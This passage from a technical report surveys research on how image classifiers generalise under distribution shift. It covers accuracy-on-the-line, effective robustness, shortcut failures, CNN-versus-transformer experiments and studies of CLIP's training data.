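In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and, for each shift, plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on held-out data from $P$ on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on data from $Q$ on the vertical axis. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2).

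On many shifts the dots fell close to a straight line, usually below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the new scores for 1,060 models on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years, where the score was accuracy in the worst region. The models included old methods such as nearest neighbours, which label an image by finding similar training images. On several shifts, changing a model's settings, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it.

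The shift bounds of learning theory don't predict this. They allow the second accuracy to be almost anything within a wide range. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Give each network a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and suppose the network is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the network's accuracy is

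$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

After the probit transform, accuracy on each test is a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one test is a linear function of accuracy on the other. For example, if $\sigma$ is 1 on both tests and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, a network with skill 1.2 falls from 80% to 69%, and one with skill 2 falls from 92% to 86%. As on the rebuilt tests, both networks lose accuracy, but the better one stays ahead and loses less.

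The model assumes that the same images are hard for all networks. If one network relies on a shortcut and another does not, a single skill number can't describe both.

Harder images seem to explain only part of the drop. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks also did worse on the rebuilt test, but their accuracy fell less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from having trained on the old distribution.

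### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on shifted data may only show that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness to separate the two. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts for a model with held-out accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

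$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_P(f)).$$

Suppose model A scores 80% on the old ImageNet test and 75% on the new one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. The line from the rebuilt test predicts $1.11 \times 80 - 20.2 = 68.6\%$ for A and 79.7% for B, so A's effective robustness is +6.4 points and B's is −3.7. B is still slightly more accurate on the new data, so an engineer who only wanted the best model for $Q$ would choose B. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a technique does more than raise ordinary accuracy.

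Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, and most techniques that were supposed to add robustness did not lift models above the trend on natural shifts. Resistance to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, was at best a weak guide to resistance to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even then not always. On newly collected datasets, three of the best such models were 1.1 to 2.1 points above the trend. (CLIP, a later network whose robustness researchers have traced to its training data, also lies above some of these lines.)

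A technique can even raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on shifted data. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to fool it. On a test of neighbouring video frames, networks trained this way scored an average of 6.7 points above the trend. But when Taori and colleagues compared networks of one common architecture, those with adversarial training were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than those without it. They were above the trend mainly because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far.

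### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, in which the task is to detect tumours. Among networks with 95% accuracy on held-out data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, showed that accuracy on new data often does not rise in line with held-out accuracy. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks and plotted their accuracies on 172 pairs of datasets. The points formed a rising line for some pairs, and a vertical line, a flat line near zero accuracy or a shapeless cloud for others. No pair gave a falling line, and held-out accuracy still predicted accuracy on the new data better than any other single measure they took on the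 original data. They concluded that maximising it remained a good strategy.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) disagreed with Wenzel's study in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each on Camelyon17 many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten groups, longer training slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled the groups and kept only the networks trained for ten passes, the plot no longer showed these downward trends and instead showed a vertical line, as in Wenzel's study.

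They found falling patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On one of these, the water-bird task, in which the background is a shortcut, stopping training at the highest held-out score gave a different network from stopping at the highest shifted score. The differences in held-out accuracy on Camelyon17 were small, so these results matter when an engineer is choosing between several strong candidates by a fraction of a point of held-out accuracy. They don't mean that a poor network is as good a choice as a strong one.

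Wrong labels can also reverse the trend between held-out and shifted accuracy. For *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images into which other researchers had built a link between region and label. With clean labels, held-out and shifted accuracy rose together. They then corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained networks until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Among these networks, higher held-out accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Among networks that did not fit every label, the trend was still upward but weaker.

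To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details of the image that are irrelevant to the right answer. These details may do little harm on new images from $P$, but a shift can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that, under certain conditions, the error under shift grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. More data with the same rate of mistakes doesn't fix this, because it contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, adding noisy data raised accuracy on held-out data but lowered it on shifted data.

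Miller and colleagues proved that simple classifiers lie near a line when the shift moves the data in a random direction unrelated to what the classifiers learned. In $d$ dimensions, departures from the line shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The line can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. A change in a shortcut is more like this second case, because it affects a feature that many networks have learned to use.

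| Pattern of dots | Likely condition | Value of the held-out score for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift; features that help on $P$ also help on $Q$ | High |
| Vertical line | Underspecification; networks with equal scores use different features | Low |
| Flat line near zero | Severe shift; almost nothing learned on $P$ carries over | None |
| No trend | Underspecification, with more varied held-out scores | Low |
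| Falling line | A feature that helps on $P$ misleads on $Q$, or networks have memorised wrong labels | Misleading |

### Averages can hide a falling line

Models with higher held-out accuracy can do better on a shifted test set overall but worse on a subset of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches for such subsets. On 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the X-rays was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 (77%), it was −0.60.

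Both numbers can be true because a model can lose accuracy on most images and still improve overall. For example, if a better model gains 20 points on 23% of the images and loses 2 points on the other 77%, its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points.

The program looks for the worst subsets, so its results don't show what a typical hospital would experience. But the team chose the subsets using some models and tested them on others, so the results are not just an accident of the search. General difficulty doesn't explain the reversal either, because the most often misclassified images still showed a weak positive correlation, while random subsets kept a strong one. The size of the problem varied a lot. In a dataset of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly falling trend was only 6% of the images.

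*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that in many popular benchmarks, accuracy on new data rises with accuracy on the original data because the benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives an example of a shortcut, in which a network has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them. This network would score well on a new test set of cows on grass, however different the pastures looked, so the test set would need cows on another background, such as sand, to expose the shortcut.

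Rankings can also change from one shifted test to another. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add snow and 13 other changes to pictures at five levels of severity. They tested more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking depended on both the type of change and its severity, so the network that ranks first in light snow may not do so in heavy snow.

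### Predicting accuracy without labels

Engineers planning to use a network at a new site usually have plenty of images from it but no labels. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from the images alone. One compares the network's average confidence on the new images with its average confidence on familiar ones and treats the difference as the expected drop in accuracy. Another, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), measures how often pairs of networks agree, which requires no labels. Where accuracy on new images is linearly related to accuracy on familiar ones, agreement tends to follow a similar line, which can then be used to estimate accuracy on the new images.

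Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 models on 29 shifted datasets. Most ranked performance well on the artificial corruptions that earlier studies had mostly used, but generally failed on natural shifts. The two-camera network from the start of the report shows how a method can fail. Its confidence was the same on every image, so the confidence method would predict no drop at the clinic, where accuracy was 14 points lower.

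*ALSA* (2025) describes a newer method that works from the network's raw output scores. Its average error stayed below 10 percentage points on every dataset in its tests, while each rival method exceeded that on at least one. This is progress, but an error of several points can still lead to the wrong decision about whether a system is fit to use. No method of this kind can always be right, because identical images can have different correct answers. The previous section described how this also limits learning from unlabelled data.

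Labels from a different shifted dataset also help. Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on one shifted dataset was a better predictor of accuracy on another than the ordinary held-out score. But the labelled sample has to be large enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes experiments in which rare groups had only two validation examples on most datasets. The validation scores were too high and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. A network that is right half the time on a rare group has a one-in-four chance of getting both examples right, so in a search over 20 such networks, about five would score perfectly on that group.

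### Why finished models can't isolate a cause

Comparing finished models shows how accuracy changes under a shift, but it is a poor way to find out which design choice is responsible, because published networks usually differ in several choices at once. In Taori and colleagues' collection, two networks were trained on the same 300 million extra images from Google. One was 1.1 points above the trend and the other 0.23 points below it. They also differed in architecture and training procedure, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference, or whether the extra images helped either network.

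The 78 ordinary models that define Taori and colleagues' trend all trained on the same ImageNet images. They may fall close to one line because they share that data, so the tight fit doesn't show that design is unimportant. It also gives little evidence of how the same architectures would perform with other data. To separate the effect of an architecture, researchers have to train different networks on the same data with the same procedure.

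## Experiments that vary the architecture

Researchers who train different architectures on the same data have mostly compared two families of image network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In these experiments, architecture affects accuracy under distribution shift, but which family is more accurate depends on the training data and procedure.

### How the two families process an image

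A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels by three, over the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it, using the same weights at every position. One layer can combine only neighbouring pixels, so the network needs many layers before any value depends on the whole image. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

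A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and high gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In each layer, self-attention updates every patch's list with a weighted mix of the lists for all the patches, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other in the first layer. It computes the weights from the patches' contents. The transformer has no built-in preference for neighbouring patches and has to learn from data which patches belong together.

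### Is self-attention the reason?

By 2021, several studies had found transformers more accurate than convolutional networks under distribution shift. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai and colleagues objected that these comparisons were unfair because the networks differed in size, training data and training procedure. They compared a small transformer, DeiT-S, with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. According to a summary in *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they matched the networks' capacity and trained both with the same optimiser, settings and image distortions.

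Convolutional networks trained with the transformer's recipe resisted deliberate attacks about as well as transformers did. The transformers were still more accurate on images that differed from the training data, such as corrupted photographs, and Bai and colleagues attributed this advantage to self-attention.

DeiT-S differs from ResNet-50 in more than self-attention, however. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested some of the other differences. They trained every network on ImageNet with the same recipe and kept the amount of arithmetic per image close to that of DeiT-S. Then they gave convolutional networks three features of transformers, leaving out self-attention:

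- an input layer that cuts the image into patches;
- much larger filters, up to 11 positions wide instead of 3;
- fewer of the layers that rescale numbers or apply a non-linear function to them.

The combination matched or beat the transformer on all four shifted tests:

| Test | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | Modified ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images with altered textures | 9.9% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
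| Accuracy on paintings, toys and other renditions | 39.2% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Accuracy on sketches | 27.7% | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| Error score on corrupted photographs (lower is better) | 51.2 | 42.8 | 42.3 |

A network without self-attention can therefore match DeiT-S under these shifts. Self-attention may still help transformers, since the experiment shows only that other design features can make up for its absence.

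Engineers who chose the patch size by held-out accuracy would have missed part of this improvement. In one convolutional network, 16-pixel patches raised accuracy on the altered textures from 10.6% to 17.0% but lowered held-out accuracy from 79.7% to 78.5%. With 8-pixel patches, the two figures were 12.7% and 79.9%, so these engineers would have picked 8-pixel patches and lost about two-thirds of the gain. Held-out accuracy was a better guide to which non-linear layer to keep. The right choice depended on the rest of the design, and a wrong one could also lower held-out accuracy by 12 points.

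### The ranking depends on the amount of data

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, compared ResNet-50 with a plain vision transformer with 88% as many weights. They trained both on the same images, in amounts from about 120,000 to 2.4 million, and averaged accuracy over four shifted versions of a 100-category ImageNet test.

With the smallest training set, the ResNet averaged 42.4% on the shifted tests and the transformer 25.6%. With the largest, the ResNet still led, by 70.2% to 57.6%. The transformer matched it only when both were pretrained on a different dataset, about 100 times the size of the smallest, scoring 54.3% to the ResNet's 53.8%. Both scores are lower than with 2.4 million images because the content of the training data matters as well as the amount. This pattern fits the difference in inductive bias, since a transformer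 has to learn from data the useful assumptions about images that are built into a convolutional network.

After training on ImageNet alone, Feuer and colleagues found the ResNet ahead by 50.5% to 47.4%, whereas Bai's and Wang's teams had found a transformer ahead after training on the same dataset. The studies used different test images, training recipes and transformers. Newer transformer designs also did much better with little data, so transformers can't be ranked as a single group. GC-ViT, for example, averaged 39.5% after training on the 120,000 images, which closed most of the gap to the ResNet.

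The same team also surveyed more than 650 published models. Transformers made up less than a third of the collection but 60 of the 100 most accurate models under shift. The published models also differed in data, size and training, so this result does not necessarily contradict the controlled experiment.

### Width, depth and size

Engineers also have many choices within one family of architectures. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 3,000 transformer architectures on ordinary ImageNet images and eight shifted datasets. The architectures varied in depth, in how many numbers represent each image patch, and in the details of each layer.

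Held-out accuracy poorly predicted how these architectures ranked on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was a set of photographs distorted so mildly that they hardly differ from the originals. The architectures with the best held-out accuracy for their size were generally not the best under shift.

The architectures had similar held-out accuracy, differing by at most 1.39 percentage points on average. Under shift, the range averaged 3.80 points and reached 11.85 on one type of shift. Because the held-out accuracies were so close, the weak ranking is compatible with the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found across models ranging from poor to excellent.

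Width had the strongest link with accuracy under distribution shift, while depth mattered only slightly. To check this, Ho and colleagues trained several variants of one standard transformer on 100 ImageNet categories and tested them on paintings, toys and other renditions. Widening the network by 9% raised accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%, while making it a third deeper lowered accuracy to 37.8%.

The 3,000 architectures were cut from three very large trained networks, 1,000 from each, and kept those networks' weights. Training each one separately would have taken too much computation. Earlier work found that networks made this way perform about as well as separately trained ones, but the ranking of the architectures could still differ somewhat if each had its own training run.

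Larger networks tend to do better under shift, though not reliably. Dünkel and colleagues tested networks on images with generated changes such as snow, fog and cartoon style. They divided the number of extra errors the changes caused in each network by the number they caused in AlexNet, the old network from the ImageNet comparison. Five sizes of one transformer, from small to huge, scored 0.75, 0.76, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.58, where lower is better. Dünkel and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the larger networks' higher accuracy on ordinary images. When data were scarce (120,000 images or fewer), Feuer's team found that adding weights could reduce accuracy under shift.

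In the same benchmark, two transformers with the same backbone but different training recipes scored 0.93 and 0.61. Two convolutional networks of comparable size, ResNet-152 and the newer ConvNeXt, scored 0.79 and 0.69. Both scores fall between the transformers' scores, so a comparison of one transformer with one convolutional network could have favoured either family, depending on which transformer was chosen.

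### Do convolutional networks rely on texture?

One popular explanation for the failures of convolutional networks is that their small filters lead them to recognise texture and ignore shape. A network that identifies an elephant by its skin would do badly on a sketch of an elephant.

The main evidence was a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and co-authors. They used an image-editing method called style transfer to combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture. Many later researchers treated this "cue-conflict" test as a standard measure of texture bias.

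*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the test is misleading, mainly because it measures which of two conflicting cues a network follows, and this can differ from the cue its accuracy depends on in normal images. A network might follow a texture because the texture is conspicuous, yet do almost as well without it.

They also found three flaws in how the test was built. The "textures" contained colours and pieces of outline, so a texture made from chairs could include recognisable parts of a chair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

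They instead removed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the squares. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the same 800 photographs into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

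| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% when the shuffling broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the 2019 result may have reflected this reliance.

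The support for that conclusion is weaker than it seems because the alterations were not equally strong. The team's measurements show that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from how much each alteration removed. Shuffling also creates artificial edges and resembles some distortions that engineers use in modern training.

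Comparisons within a column are safer, since every network received the same images. Modern training raised the ResNet's figure for local shape from 28% to 62%, about the same as the transformer's, with no change to its architecture. Training does not explain everything either, since EfficientNet and some other convolutional networks still depended heavily on local shape, although the team had not matched their training procedures.

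The training data also affect which features a network uses. ResNet-50 relied more on colour when the team trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images. It is also unclear how much the dispute matters for reliability, since Burgert and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted generalisation.

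### A convolutional network that ignored spatial structure

An architecture can make a pattern easy to represent without making the network learn it. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues give an example from cancer diagnosis. They took thin sections of prostate tissue from 14 patients and imaged them in ten bands of infrared light, which different molecules absorb to different degrees. Then they stained the same sections with the dyes pathologists normally use and photographed them in colour. This gave 9,639 pairs of small images, and the task was to say whether each contained a tumour.

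ResNet-50 was trained from scratch on either stained or infrared images and tested on patients outside the training data, using 15 different splits of the patients. The network trained on stained images was right 83.9% of the time, and the one trained on infrared images 76.4%. Always answering "no tumour" would score about 69%, because that share of the images had no tumour. Still, without the stained images for comparison, 76.4% might have seemed reasonable for a hard task.

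To check whether the infrared images lacked the necessary information, the team trained another network to convert them into artificial stained images. A classifier trained on these conversions scored 83.2%, almost as much as with real stains. The conversion network receives only the infrared image of each new section, so that image already contained nearly everything the classifier needed. Converting stained images to infrared was less reliable, which suggests that the infrared images contain more information than the stained ones.

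The team then removed spatial detail step by step, until each image was one average colour or one average infrared spectrum, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on the stained images but by less than half a point on the infrared images. The network trained on full infrared images gave the same answer as the one trained only on average spectra for 84% of test images. In effect, a network designed to find spatial patterns had learned to classify tissue by its average chemistry. This makes small tumours particularly easy to miss, because they barely change the average.

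Oh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that training tends to find simple solutions. The average spectrum was enough to classify 82.6% of the training images correctly, so the network had little need to learn the structure of the tissue. The full network fit the training images about five percentage points better than the spectrum-only one, but this extra learning didn't help on new patients. In stained images, by contrast, colour alone is a poor guide, so the network has to learn shapes and textures to reduce the error.

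Other results fit this explanation. Networks trained on a single infrared band relied less on fine spatial detail when the band was more informative by itself. Compressing the ten bands to three lowered accuracy in all three versions the team tried, so the number of bands was not the problem.

Converting the infrared images into artificial stains gave 83.2% accuracy, higher than any of the changes tested to the architecture or training. Replacing ResNet-50 with each of three newer designs of similar capacity, including a transformer, raised accuracy to between 77.3% and 78.9%. Sixteen standard changes to training were also tested, such as distorting the colours or giving more weight to difficult examples. The best of these, training a second network with extra weight on the images that the first had got wrong, reached 80.4%. Combining the infrared images with the artificial stains did slightly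 better than the stains alone, at 84.7%.

These differences are uncertain because, with only 14 patients, the accuracies varied by several points between splits. The labels may also have favoured the stained images, which experts had used to locate the tumours. In another study, spatial context did improve accuracy on infrared images of prostate tissue, so the failure is not general to infrared imaging. The network in that study classified individual pixels, which gave it far more labels to learn from. The result is best read as a warning about one combination of data and training, in which changing the architecture helped by at most 2.5 points.

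### Choosing an architecture on one dataset

Engineers often choose an architecture because it did well on ImageNet, then train it for a different task. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2022), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, tested whether designs that do well on ImageNet also do well on other datasets. They generated 500 convolutional architectures that needed about the same amount of arithmetic, and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. They tested each network on the same kind of images it had trained on, so the experiment concerns whether a design generalises to new tasks, not whether a trained network does.

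For each dataset they calculated a rank correlation with ImageNet, which is 1 if both put the architectures in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. They then repeated the comparison with versions of ImageNet cut down to roughly the same number of categories as the other dataset:

| Dataset | Categories | Correlation with full ImageNet | Correlation with reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
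| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The eighth dataset, of cracks in concrete, was so easy that differences between architectures were probably random. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that, for the last three datasets in the table, choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing one at random.

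The number of categories mattered more than visual similarity, which does not explain the pattern. Although ImageNet consists of everyday photographs, an architecture's performance on it predicted performance on museum specimens of insects very well and on natural scenes badly. To check whether having fewer images was responsible, the team also tested a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 categories but only ten images in each. Cutting images this way improved the correlations much less than removing categories did.

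The experiment trained small networks, which use about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of ResNet-152, for only ten passes through the ImageNet data. Larger networks or longer training might change some of the rankings. The results also apply less directly to fine-tuning a pretrained network, which starts with learned features as well as an architecture.

Part of the mismatch came from depth. The best architectures for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for power lines and natural scenes had fewer than ten, and error on those two datasets rose as networks got deeper. An engineer who used the best ImageNet architecture for a power-line detector would probably get a network that was too deep, and could check by training a few shallower ones on the power-line images.

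## Experiments that vary the training data

Much of the evidence on training data comes from studies of CLIP, an image network that OpenAI released in 2021. Its accuracy was only about 6 percentage points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test than on the original, about half the usual drop. It was also unusually accurate on sketches, paintings and objects photographed from odd angles. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and researchers spent the next few years working out which was responsible.

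OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. A contrastive loss pushes the lists for an image and its own caption closer together, and those for mismatched images and captions apart. CLIP can classify a photograph without any training on ImageNet's labels by comparing it with a short prompt for each category, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picking the closest match.

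### Five possible causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy lies above the trend line for ordinary models. These were the number of training images, the distribution they came from, the captions in training, the prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss. CLIP's developers had already found that architecture and network size made no difference.

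To test the effect of captions, the team needed images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained a CLIP model on these images with the captions, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with the labels. The relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy was roughly the same for both models, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model with OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

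They also removed nearly all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP more robust. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust given their ImageNet accuracy.

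Prompts and the contrastive loss were no better explanations. In more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, effective robustness rose only when ordinary accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Several contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size by relying on earlier work by Taori's and Miller's teams, who found that training on random subsets of a dataset lowers accuracy but doesn't change effective robustness.

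*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* concluded that the training distribution was almost entirely responsible for CLIP's robustness. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting engineers use a wide range of web images without labelling them. The argument rests partly on ruling out other causes, and the evidence on dataset size came from datasets much smaller than CLIP's 400 million images. More directly, models trained on a collection of Flickr images were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet. But these results don't identify which properties of a distribution make models robust.

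### Had CLIP already seen the test images?

A large enough sample of the web may include the test images or very similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such images in LAION-400M, a public dataset that other researchers have used to reproduce CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data and 35% of those without a close match.

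The team then took a 200-million-image version of LAION, added ImageNet, and removed every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would score about 14%, so the close matches accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage.

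However, the procedure compared images one at a time. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, cars and everything else. CLIP could still learn what sketches look like from the remaining sketches.

### Removing a whole style

The same research group later removed drawings and paintings altogether. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term domain contamination for training data that contain images in the style of the test, even if none duplicates a test image. The group labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or as ambiguous, and used these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the full set were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Renditions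 still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset from the earlier experiment after close matches had been removed.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images, nearly all of them photographs, and on other sets of the same size that included renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
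|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none. The ratio was about the same at every training-set size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. The researchers conclude that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new domains.

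That conclusion fits drawings better than photographs. On the rebuilt ImageNet test and two sets of unusual photographs, CLIP trained only on natural images had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on all of LAION. Drawings and other renditions in the training data therefore can't explain why CLIP loses less accuracy than older networks on new photographs. The reason may be that web photographs vary more in angle, lighting and setting than ImageNet's do, but the experiment didn't test this.

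Training on photographs also somewhat improved accuracy on renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, though each added rendition helped much more than an added photograph. Mixtures of the two produced the best overall results. Mayilvahanan and colleagues give the best ratio of renditions to photographs as 1:3 to 1:1 in one place and 1:1 to 3:1 in another, so only 1:1 fits both.

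Another experiment suggests that seeing the right data isn't the whole explanation. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP and other robust models. If good representations were all that mattered, the copies should have been about as robust as the originals. On the ImageNet-based tests, the copies closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did worse on wildlife photographs and on a dataset of several artistic styles. The researchers argue that networks learn background features during training even when these don't help to predict the answer. They rejected the simpler explanation, that CLIP had already seen similar images, because of the study that removed close matches. But millions of renditions remained after that removal, so the simpler explanation is still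 possible for drawings.

### Covering more domains

Even if a network's apparent generalisation is an illusion, engineers could reply that they only need the network to work. If users will show it drawings, the engineers can train it on drawings. In the table above, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point and raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points. Learning theory also supports including some data from every condition.

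This remedy requires engineers to know which conditions to cover. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training data lacks one. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus different combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick line drawings, keeping the datasets about the same size. Every model then classified the same sketches.

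| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other categories that were possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Variety raised accuracy by about 11 points even without any sketches, but accuracy was still 14 points lower than for a model trained on sketches of the tested categories. Adding sketches of only some categories slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a limited set of objects, looking like a sketch becomes evidence for those objects. Their test supports this explanation, since accuracy rose when the added sketches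 showed objects that were not possible answers. Similarly, if a clinic with an unusual camera supplied images of only one disease, a network might learn to associate the camera with the disease.

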